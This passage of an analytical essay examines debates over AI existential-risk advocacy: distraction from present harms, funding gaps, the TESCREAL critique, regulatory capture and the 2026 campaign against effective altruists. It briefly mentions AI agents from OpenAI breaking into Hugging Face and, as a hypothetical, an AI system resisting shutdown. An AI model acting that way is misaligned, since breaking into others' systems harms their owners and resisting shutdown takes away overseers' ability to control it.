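Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted significance levels. Both increases in the first row and the 0.18 increase in the second row passed the stricter test. In Study 1, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms as well.

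The 0.42-point drop in Study 2 is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 found no drop, and its published figures imply that any real drop there was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. A small distraction effect might therefore exist in some conditions, but a large and general one is unlikely.

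Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

That caution is sensible, because reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for a year. If an editor replaces a story about biased hiring software with one about extinction, readers may never hear about the software. Nobody in the experiments lost information this way. The main analysis also used ratings, so people could rate every danger as serious without having to put one above another, as a ranking would have required.

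Grunewald looked for such changes outside the laboratory, using Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 subjects, critics and organisations concerned with present harms, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was positive for Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, but slightly negative for "AI ethics" and "copyright".

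Searches for both "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose over the period, which weakens one possible interpretation of this, that the critics became better known while some of their subjects lost attention. Grunewald also admits that his model is too simple, since something he did not measure could have affected several kinds of search at once.

Campaigners have some reason to talk about present harms even if extinction is their main worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and found that concern rises when people hear about nearer dangers such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that people find extinction hard to relate to their own lives and avoid thinking about death. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the findings. If they are right, campaigns against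 extinction may increasingly draw attention to present harms.

### Officials' time

Surveys of the public don't measure what legislators focus on. A voter can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a committee with time for only one AI hearing in a month may have to choose between them. Legislators also judge what is urgent partly from what they hear from advisers and lobbyists, some of whom came through congressional fellowships that AI safety donors fund. The political agenda could therefore change even if public concern did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

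Grunewald's evidence on officials comes from the months after the 2023 letters. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference. These actions suggest that officials had not forgotten present harms, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

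The British summit at Bletchley Park that November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if ministers give the other processes comparable attention, but the summit's agenda does not show whether they do.

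Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the critics' argument largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk works at FLI, but readers can check the paper's examples.

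Neither Swoboda's team nor Grunewald can show what officials would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. Suppose, in an invented example, that a legislature held ten hearings on AI one year, eight of them on present harms, and 30 the next year, 12 of them on present harms. Hearings on present harms would have risen by half, while their share of the total fell from 80% to 40%. Defenders of the AI safety network could cite the rise in number, and critics the fall in share. To judge who was right, one would also need to know whether warnings about extinction led to the extra hearings or replaced some that would otherwise have been about bias or surveillance.

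Some critics see a shift towards safety in officials' language, even when officials still mention present harms. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the 2022 Blueprint treated discrimination and bias as part of safety, and argues that policy has increasingly focused on safety since ChatGPT. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in November 2023 of threats to individuals and communities as well as to all humanity. Brian Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still made "safe AI" the basis of policy. Such a shift could matter, because a safety agency may hire engineers to test models and leave nobody to investigate employers or landlords. However, Harris's speech is weak evidence of how an agency will spend its time.

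Britain's House of Lords said fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The autumn of 2026 would be a much better test of crowding out than 2023, because Congress was far more alarmed. Counting hearings and staff assignments by type of harm, before and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, could show whether work on surveillance or bias declined.

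### Funders' money

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's subjects as the arts, work, democracy, education and security. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), the foundations want AI's developers to have less control over its future.

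Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year. The funders on Manifund's list of AI safety funders account for about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly 6 and 18 times as much. The comparison is rough. Humanity AI's figure includes work that has little to do with preventing harm, such as supporting the arts, and leaves out other funding for work on present harms. Manifund's totals include some spending on pandemics and other dangers. But these differences could explain the gap only if a great deal of funding for present harms is missing from the comparison.

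Humanity AI has also started slowly. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that it announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026 but set aside $10 million for a later open call. Another $3 million went to a programme on AI and civic life led by the research institute Data & Society, leaving about $5 million for grants of $500,000 each. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) names the AI Now Institute and DAIR among the recipients. Coefficient Giving has committed up to $160 million to Resolution alone, about 30 times the total of those $500,000 grants.

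A large funding gap does not show that one cause took money from the other. Evidence of that would be a donor who stopped funding work on bias in order to fund work on extinction risk, or who would have funded work on bias if the extinction argument had not come along. The two causes have mostly relied on different donors. Outside AI, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have mainly funded causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so if their AI grants displaced anything, it may have been malaria prevention.

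The Ford Foundation's grants are also evidence that attention to extinction did not simply displace funding for present harms. By Grunewald's figures, Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the annual rate from about $330,000 to $550,000. The Algorithmic Justice League received $1.33 million over three years that month, more than Ford's three previous grants to it combined. In November 2023, ten foundations announced over $200 million for work on present harms. Ford may have planned its August grants before the public worried much about extinction, so they provide little evidence about later years.

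Companies may offer a better example of substitution, since a single firm can move staff and money from one kind of safety work to another. Lazar and Nelson's observation about shrinking trust and safety teams would fit this, but a company can also cut those teams to save money. Budgets showing that the same money went to research on advanced AI would be much stronger evidence.

Unequal funding can affect policy even if attention to extinction doesn't crowd out present harms. A group that can pay 20 policy specialists will meet more officials than a group that can pay two. Gebru describes a similar effect on research in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She says that she used to be able to avoid people who worried about superintelligence easily, but that their money and companies now dominate her field and prevent her from doing her job.

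Any comparison is approximate because some spending serves both causes, such as the OpenAI Foundation's grants for AI resilience and Americans for Responsible Innovation's lobbying. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the causes overlap, because harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Disinformation, for example, could make it harder for governments to cooperate in a pandemic. The paper suggests ways this might happen but does not estimate how likely they are, so a funder cannot use it to work out how far work on disinformation would reduce the risk of extinction.

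### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, also criticise the ideas behind the AI safety network. They group seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, prominent in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI will improve itself until it vastly exceeds us.
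- **Cosmism:** our descendants should colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism:** the movements and the view of the future that supplied many of AI safety's early recruits.

Torres starts with the history of transhumanism. Some early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to breed "better" humans and also hoped to create a superior species that would replace us. Later transhumanists took up this hope but relied on new technology instead of selective breeding. Some of them, or people close to them, then helped establish artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal of the AI field. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Gebru and Torres conclude that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes came with the goal. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarises their argument, they say that the builders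 of AGI harm marginalised groups and use the language of safety to evade accountability.

Parts of this history are plainly right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as an attempt to speed up smarter-than-human AI, and Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, was active in the extropian movement. But a shared history does not mean everyone in these movements now holds the same beliefs. Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label usefully points out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, but that Torres too often treats the movements as one ideology. For example, many effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists.

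The label also covers political enemies: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and Marc Andreessen, whose money helped Leading the Future oppose strict regulation. Torres recognises the split and says the two sides want much the same future but disagree about whether AGI will kill everyone first. For a government deciding whether to permit AGI, that disagreement matters more than the shared vision of colonising space.

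The intellectual origins of a concern do not determine whether the risk is real. Eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed important parts of modern statistics, but their politics do not make a correlation less valid. Similarly, a system that resists shutdown would be dangerous whatever Bostrom believed in the 1990s. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who does not.

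The intellectual ancestry of existential-risk advocacy is more relevant to what people should want from AI if they survive it than to whether AI threatens their survival. If a small group with similar ideas decides what counts as a good future, it may overlook people whose lives it does not value. Gebru and Torres are right to ask who makes that decision, but warnings about extinction could be correct even if the people giving them should not make it.

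They also make an argument that does not depend on where these ideas came from. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test one as undefined as AGI. MIRI similarly worries that nobody can check what goals a system trained by modern methods will end up with. According to Brennan, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. On that question, Torres is closer to MIRI than many people who work in AI safety are.

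### Where the two camps cooperate

People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms want some of the same rules. DAIR criticised the pause letter but agreed with FLI that people need ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. DAIR also wanted companies to document their training data and models and to answer for what their products do. Many AI safety groups support similar transparency and liability requirements.

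But rules of the same type can protect against different harms. California's SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so it does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased system. Swoboda and colleagues write that removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination without making a superintelligence any safer. A legislator who has time for only one bill may therefore have to choose which harms to address, even if both camps want "transparency".

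The dispute over the pause letter was also about FLI's use of Gebru and Bender's paper to support it. They and their co-author Margaret Mitchell objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." That November, Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. A later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups but finds considerable overlap in what they want.

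Some people outside both camps want to keep the subjects separate. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund calls it absurd to use one term for both human extinction and the diversity of generated pictures. He has a point about clarity, since a company could use a broad definition to claim progress on "safety" while working only on the easier problems. But a narrow definition could let a company ignore discrimination because it does not threaten human survival.

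AI safety groups and groups focused on present harms have cooperated more on legislation than on definitions. The progressive group Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 alongside AI safety groups. In 2025, children's advocates and AI safety groups both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which threatened rules against present harms as well as catastrophes. A narrower federal bill could divide them. If Congress offered strong rules on catastrophic risks in exchange for blocking state laws on discrimination or children's safety, some AI safety groups might accept, and their allies would lose the laws they care about most.

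## The charge of regulatory capture and coordinated alarm

Opponents of the AI safety network accuse it of spreading fear to win rules that would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Strict rules can have that effect, although exempting small firms largely prevents it. In September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies also claimed that the network had planned the public alarm about AI. The network's members share funders, and some planned publicity together. There is much less evidence that they doubt their own warnings, and the accusers have not shown that a political party or a foreign government directs them.

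### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or some of its firms shape rules for their own benefit. It can happen even when the people campaigning for the rules are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to work together, because the Baptists' support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

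Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in OpenAI and many startups, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He was also suspicious of people whose salaries or grants depend on the alarm. As a warning, he cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, when campaigners wanted to break up the biggest banks but those banks ended up larger.

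The best example for this argument came a month earlier, when Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable AI systems. A licence can protect existing companies more than an ordinary rule does, because a newcomer cannot sell anything until it has one. Altman told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies, but an agency might not follow that advice.

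Fixed costs can also favour large firms. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer, large or small, $5 million a year for audits and lawyers. Before the rule takes effect, two firms each keep 10% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $200 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 12.5% |
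| Profit under the rule | $195 million | Loss of $1 million |
| Profit if firms with revenue under $500 million are exempt | $195 million | $4 million |

Without an exemption, the small firm closes. The large firm is still worse off than before, even if it wins all the small firm's customers, because they add only $4 million and bring its profit to $199 million. It gains only if weaker competition lets it raise prices. A 1% increase would add about $20 million, bringing its profit to about $219 million. A large firm therefore has reason to want such a rule only if it expects to gain more from its rivals' losses than the rule costs it.

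The exemption reverses the small firm's disadvantage. It also gives a firm just under the threshold a weak reason not to grow, since $5 million would be only a tenth of that firm's profit. Exemptions do not protect every startup, because many build their products on models that large companies publish for free, and they could lose access if the rules led those companies to stop publishing them. Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, often made this argument.

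A rule may be worth having even if a company would profit from it. When DuPont came out in favour of international limits on ozone-destroying gases in 1986, it was a leading maker of them and could expect to sell the substitutes, but the damage to the ozone layer was real.

Most large AI companies have not behaved like "bootleggers", who support regulation because they profit from it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, perhaps because they preferred no rule to one that would hurt their rivals more. Anthropic fits the model better, since it supported SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did. But SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for large developers. Business groups complained about that size threshold, although removing it would have brought more small firms under the law.

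An agreement among the leading companies to slow down, which Dario Amodei called for in September 2026, would carry a greater risk of capture. It could spare them the cost of racing each other while preserving their lead over everyone else, and competition law normally restricts such agreements. DataRepublican, a conservative data analyst, alleges "convenient regulatory capture" just before the companies list on the stock market. The timing is a weak argument because Anthropic had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and investors were paying for fast growth, so a slowdown could have left it with less revenue to meet those commitments.

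### The campaign against "doomers"

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer with respect to SB 53, but selling to startups is a weaker defence, because Anthropic could value them as customers and still want to keep out those that develop competing models.

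According to Scribner, Sacks also argues that groups linked to effective altruism (EA) belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could make the United States less competitive. This view became close to an official position in mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

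A week later, a memo about effective altruism (EA) was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' concern for farmed shrimp. The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement and calls their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei does have a tie to the movement through her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, but both siblings deny being effective altruists. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of them to Dario Amodei.

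The philosopher Peter Singer, whom the memo calls a major forerunner of the movement, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He says that the memo exaggerates his importance and that its author dug up his most controversial opinions without showing that they had influenced anyone in EA. He has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into reducing present suffering and 35% into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. The survey is a good answer to the claim that EA is mainly about AI doom, but Singer acknowledges that concern about AI has grown a lot since then.

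Leaders of effective altruism (EA) organisations have been conciliatory. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said it was good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, although this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told", Khaleej Times reports. Having no leader makes central direction less likely, but it does not address the complaint that a few donors pay for most of the work on AI.

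The administration had its own reasons for the attack. Singer suspects that it was still angry with Anthropic for refusing in February to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human control. Forlini adds that officials feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown could hurt the stock market. These motives do not make the accusations false, any more than a donor's shares make a warning about AI false. The campaign did not calm the public. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, although Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic earlier that month may have influenced them more than the administration did.

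The two best-known official inquiries that autumn were into AI companies, and neither examined whether campaigners had coordinated the alarm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company in November. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, also over hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he had seen nobody at the companies or in AI safety object to the commission's investigation.

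### Checking the maps

Several critics have tried to prove the charge by mapping who funds, employs and knows whom. Since 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, has used her newsletter, *AI Panic*, to trace AI safety groups to effective altruist donors. DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruism network after Coxon's resignation. By then, other conservatives had begun tracing the funding of the evaluation group METR. The Stanford Review makes the most detailed accusation, that effective altruists planned a campaign around the break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Some of the links in its account are checked in the table.

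| Claim in The Stanford Review | What is known |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI) | He is one of five founders and sits on the board. Max Tegmark has been its president for most of its history, and Vitalik Buterin is by far its largest donor. |
| Public First gets most of its money from Anthropic | Anthropic had given at most 40% of it by July 2026 and had ruled out using its gifts to influence federal elections. |
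| The employees' letter called on the government to slow AI down | It asked for help in developing tools for slowing AI, not for a slowdown. |
| Page Hedley and Steven Adler, who lead Guidelight, have ties to EA | Hedley did work for the grantmaker Longview. But both men had also worked at OpenAI, which the article leaves out. |
| Anthropic is among the top donors to Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Companies cannot give to federal candidates directly, so such lists usually count gifts from employees and company-linked committees. |
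| Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the break-in, used to work at Coefficient Giving | This is correct. |
| Coefficient is one of Redwood Research's largest donors | This is correct. |

The mistake about Tallinn matters because the article uses it to connect two of Encode's funders, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), to a single leader. Tallinn is influential in both, but FLI can act without his money. The link to Obernolte is also weak evidence that he was serving the network, since his bill would override parts of the state laws that AI safety groups worked hardest to pass.

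Other links are accurate but prove very little. The Review includes EA Forum accounts, which anyone can open, and reports that a founder of Redwood once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her role in the collapse of FTX. It also mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, but Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the fund collapsed in 2022.

The largest sum in these accounts is also misleading. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* says that EA has put billions into the debate over AI. It cites the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, which puts the total at $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes left-leaning political causes and nonprofit grantmaking. The main AI safety funders gave about $566 million in 2025, their largest year up to then, so six years of their giving would fall well short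 of $5.9 billion. Bull Moose Project also describes a $40 billion pledge by Anthropic's founders as part of a "fight to manipulate American public opinion". The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but they have not reserved it for AI or advertising.

### Shared funding and coordination

Critics are right that many of these groups share funders. The groups disclose much of this funding, but some links are hard for the public to see. For example, Humans First, which campaigns on AI among Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy funded.

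The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Jason Matheny used a little-known law to hire staff at the Biden White House. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. These ties raise a real question about conflicts of interest. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before Anthropic had released any product, so the documents are better evidence that the network had access to government than that it did favours for the company.

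Shared funding is poor evidence that AI safety groups coordinate. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money from the field's main funders in 2025, so many groups would have it as a funder whether or not they coordinated. Better evidence would be a message, a shared draft or a payment for a particular action, dated before the event it was meant to influence.

There is some evidence of this kind for Coxon's resignation. According to The Stanford Review, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, reposted the warning within 15 minutes, so they probably knew it was coming. Encode had also helped with the employees' letter in July.

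Companies and politicians routinely arrange interviews and tell allies in advance. The Review makes the much larger claim that a "premeditated effort" connected everything from July to September, but it offers nothing from before the break-in that sets out such a plan. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood to investigate. The people alleged to be coordinating also disagreed about what to ask for. Nate Soares criticised the employees' letter as too soft, and Coxon wanted Congress to let companies regulate themselves for now, while others wanted an immediate ban.

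The network does coordinate its recruiting. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accuses the Centre for Effective Altruism of paying recent graduates to convert students, and quotes the Centre's job advertisement. The article calls this indoctrination, but many religious and political groups also pay campus organisers. The complaint would be more serious if the organisers pretended to be students, as the article alleges. Either way, such recruiting can explain why many people in AI safety think alike without being told to.

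### Whether they believe their warnings

The accusers disagree about whether effective altruists are sincere. DataRepublican portrays them as believers who would stop AI by almost any means. The Stanford Review suspects that they use safety to distract people from their real motives. The two descriptions could fit different people, but not the same person.

People's beliefs are easier to judge when they give something up or take a risk to act on them. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares a little over two months before the company listed. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. According to Mowshowitz, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was working on chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. These people may be wrong about the danger, and some gained attention by leaving, but someone insincere would probably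 have kept the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears date from the early 2000s, long before there was a large AI industry for his warnings to protect.

Mowshowitz also argues against the charge that the warnings are marketing. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage employees from talking about extinction, mainly through social pressure, which they would not do if they wanted to frighten the public. This is some evidence against a marketing plan, but a company could want its chief executive to give carefully chosen warnings and its staff to keep quiet.

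DataRepublican raises a different objection, that because effective altruists treat extinction as an infinite loss, they need only show that its probability is not zero. This is a fair criticism of some longtermist arguments, but it does not apply to the warnings that alarmed Congress in 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, which would give even someone who cares only about her own family reason to worry. A critic would need to show that his estimate is too high.

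The executives' sincerity is harder to judge, because they ask for rules in general while their companies or colleagues often oppose particular ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House safety accord in September 2026. At the time, Leading the Future, a group to which he and his wife had given $25 million, was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races and opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). OpenAI says the gift was personal. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accuses industry leaders of "lip service to regulation".

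Reuters found that Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm had given Leading the Future a combined $50 million, which supports the lower of the reported totals for its fundraising. Yandle's model applies to these donors too. Some people sincerely believe that strict rules would hold back medicine and economic growth, and investors in AI companies stand to profit if those people win. The industry funds both sides, since Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action. Anyone who argues that AI companies are all paying for alarm to get strict rules has to explain why Leading the Future exists.

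### Party politics and foreign influence

The network leans left. About 70% of effective altruists in the 2024 survey that Forlini cites were left-leaning. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, calls Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor, and most of Public First's spending on candidates supported Democrats. The Bull Moose Project claims that 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats. Even if that figure is right, it covers only donors at one company and doesn't show that the Democratic Party controls AI safety.

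Several facts count against the claim that the Democratic Party controls the network. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the network's most ambitious bill, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Republicans have written AI safety bills in Utah and in Congress. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed FLI's statement against superintelligence in 2025. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate the largest AI models immediately. Public First Action started a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That project could be part of a sincere effort to build a broad coalition or a way to make a mostly Democratic campaign look broader, but a group controlled by the Democratic Party would have little reason to spend so much on Republicans.

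The accusers offer even less evidence of foreign control. Trump has claimed that a conspiracy against data centres benefits only China, as Yáñez-Richards reports for the news agency EFE. A slowdown only in the United States might well help China, but that would not be evidence that the Chinese government arranged it. Most advocates of a halt want a treaty that would also bind China.

Some of the network's money comes from abroad. Tallinn is Estonian, Macroscopic is Swiss and ControlAI is based in London. American law lets foreigners give to charities but bars them from paying for election campaigns. Public First Action has anonymous donors, which makes it harder for the public to check that all its election money is American. Naming them would be the simplest way to settle the question.

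### The left's version

Critics on the left say that EA serves the rich. The New Republic argues that the movement, and longtermism in particular, gives billionaires a moral excuse for getting richer, because they can claim that their money will eventually do more good than anyone else's. The clearest example is Bankman-Fried, whom effective altruists had encouraged to take a well-paid job so that he could give more away. After FTX collapsed, he admitted to a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

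The magazine also criticises the way effective altruists compare causes. It gives the invented example of a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. The same money could buy enough mosquito nets to save up to eight children's lives, so a strict effective altruist might conclude that the programme does harm by spending it on something else. The magazine accepts that many effective altruists do not reason so rigidly and that some fund worthwhile projects. It fears that comparing causes this way leads effective altruists to trust a small elite to decide what everyone else needs.

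Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, makes a similar complaint from the right. Yáñez-Richards quotes him comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, on the grounds that in both a few enlightened people claim the right to restrain everyone else for their own good.

The New Republic's argument explains why EA appeals to some very rich people better than it explains what AI safety groups ask governments to do. Strict liability, outside audits and a ban on superintelligence would all cost the owners of AI companies money, and some of the richest investors in technology are paying to stop such rules. But a billionaire who supports rules that would reduce his wealth can still have far more influence than other people over which dangers governments hear about. Moskovitz and Tallinn, whom voters cannot remove, have this influence whether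 or not they gain from it.
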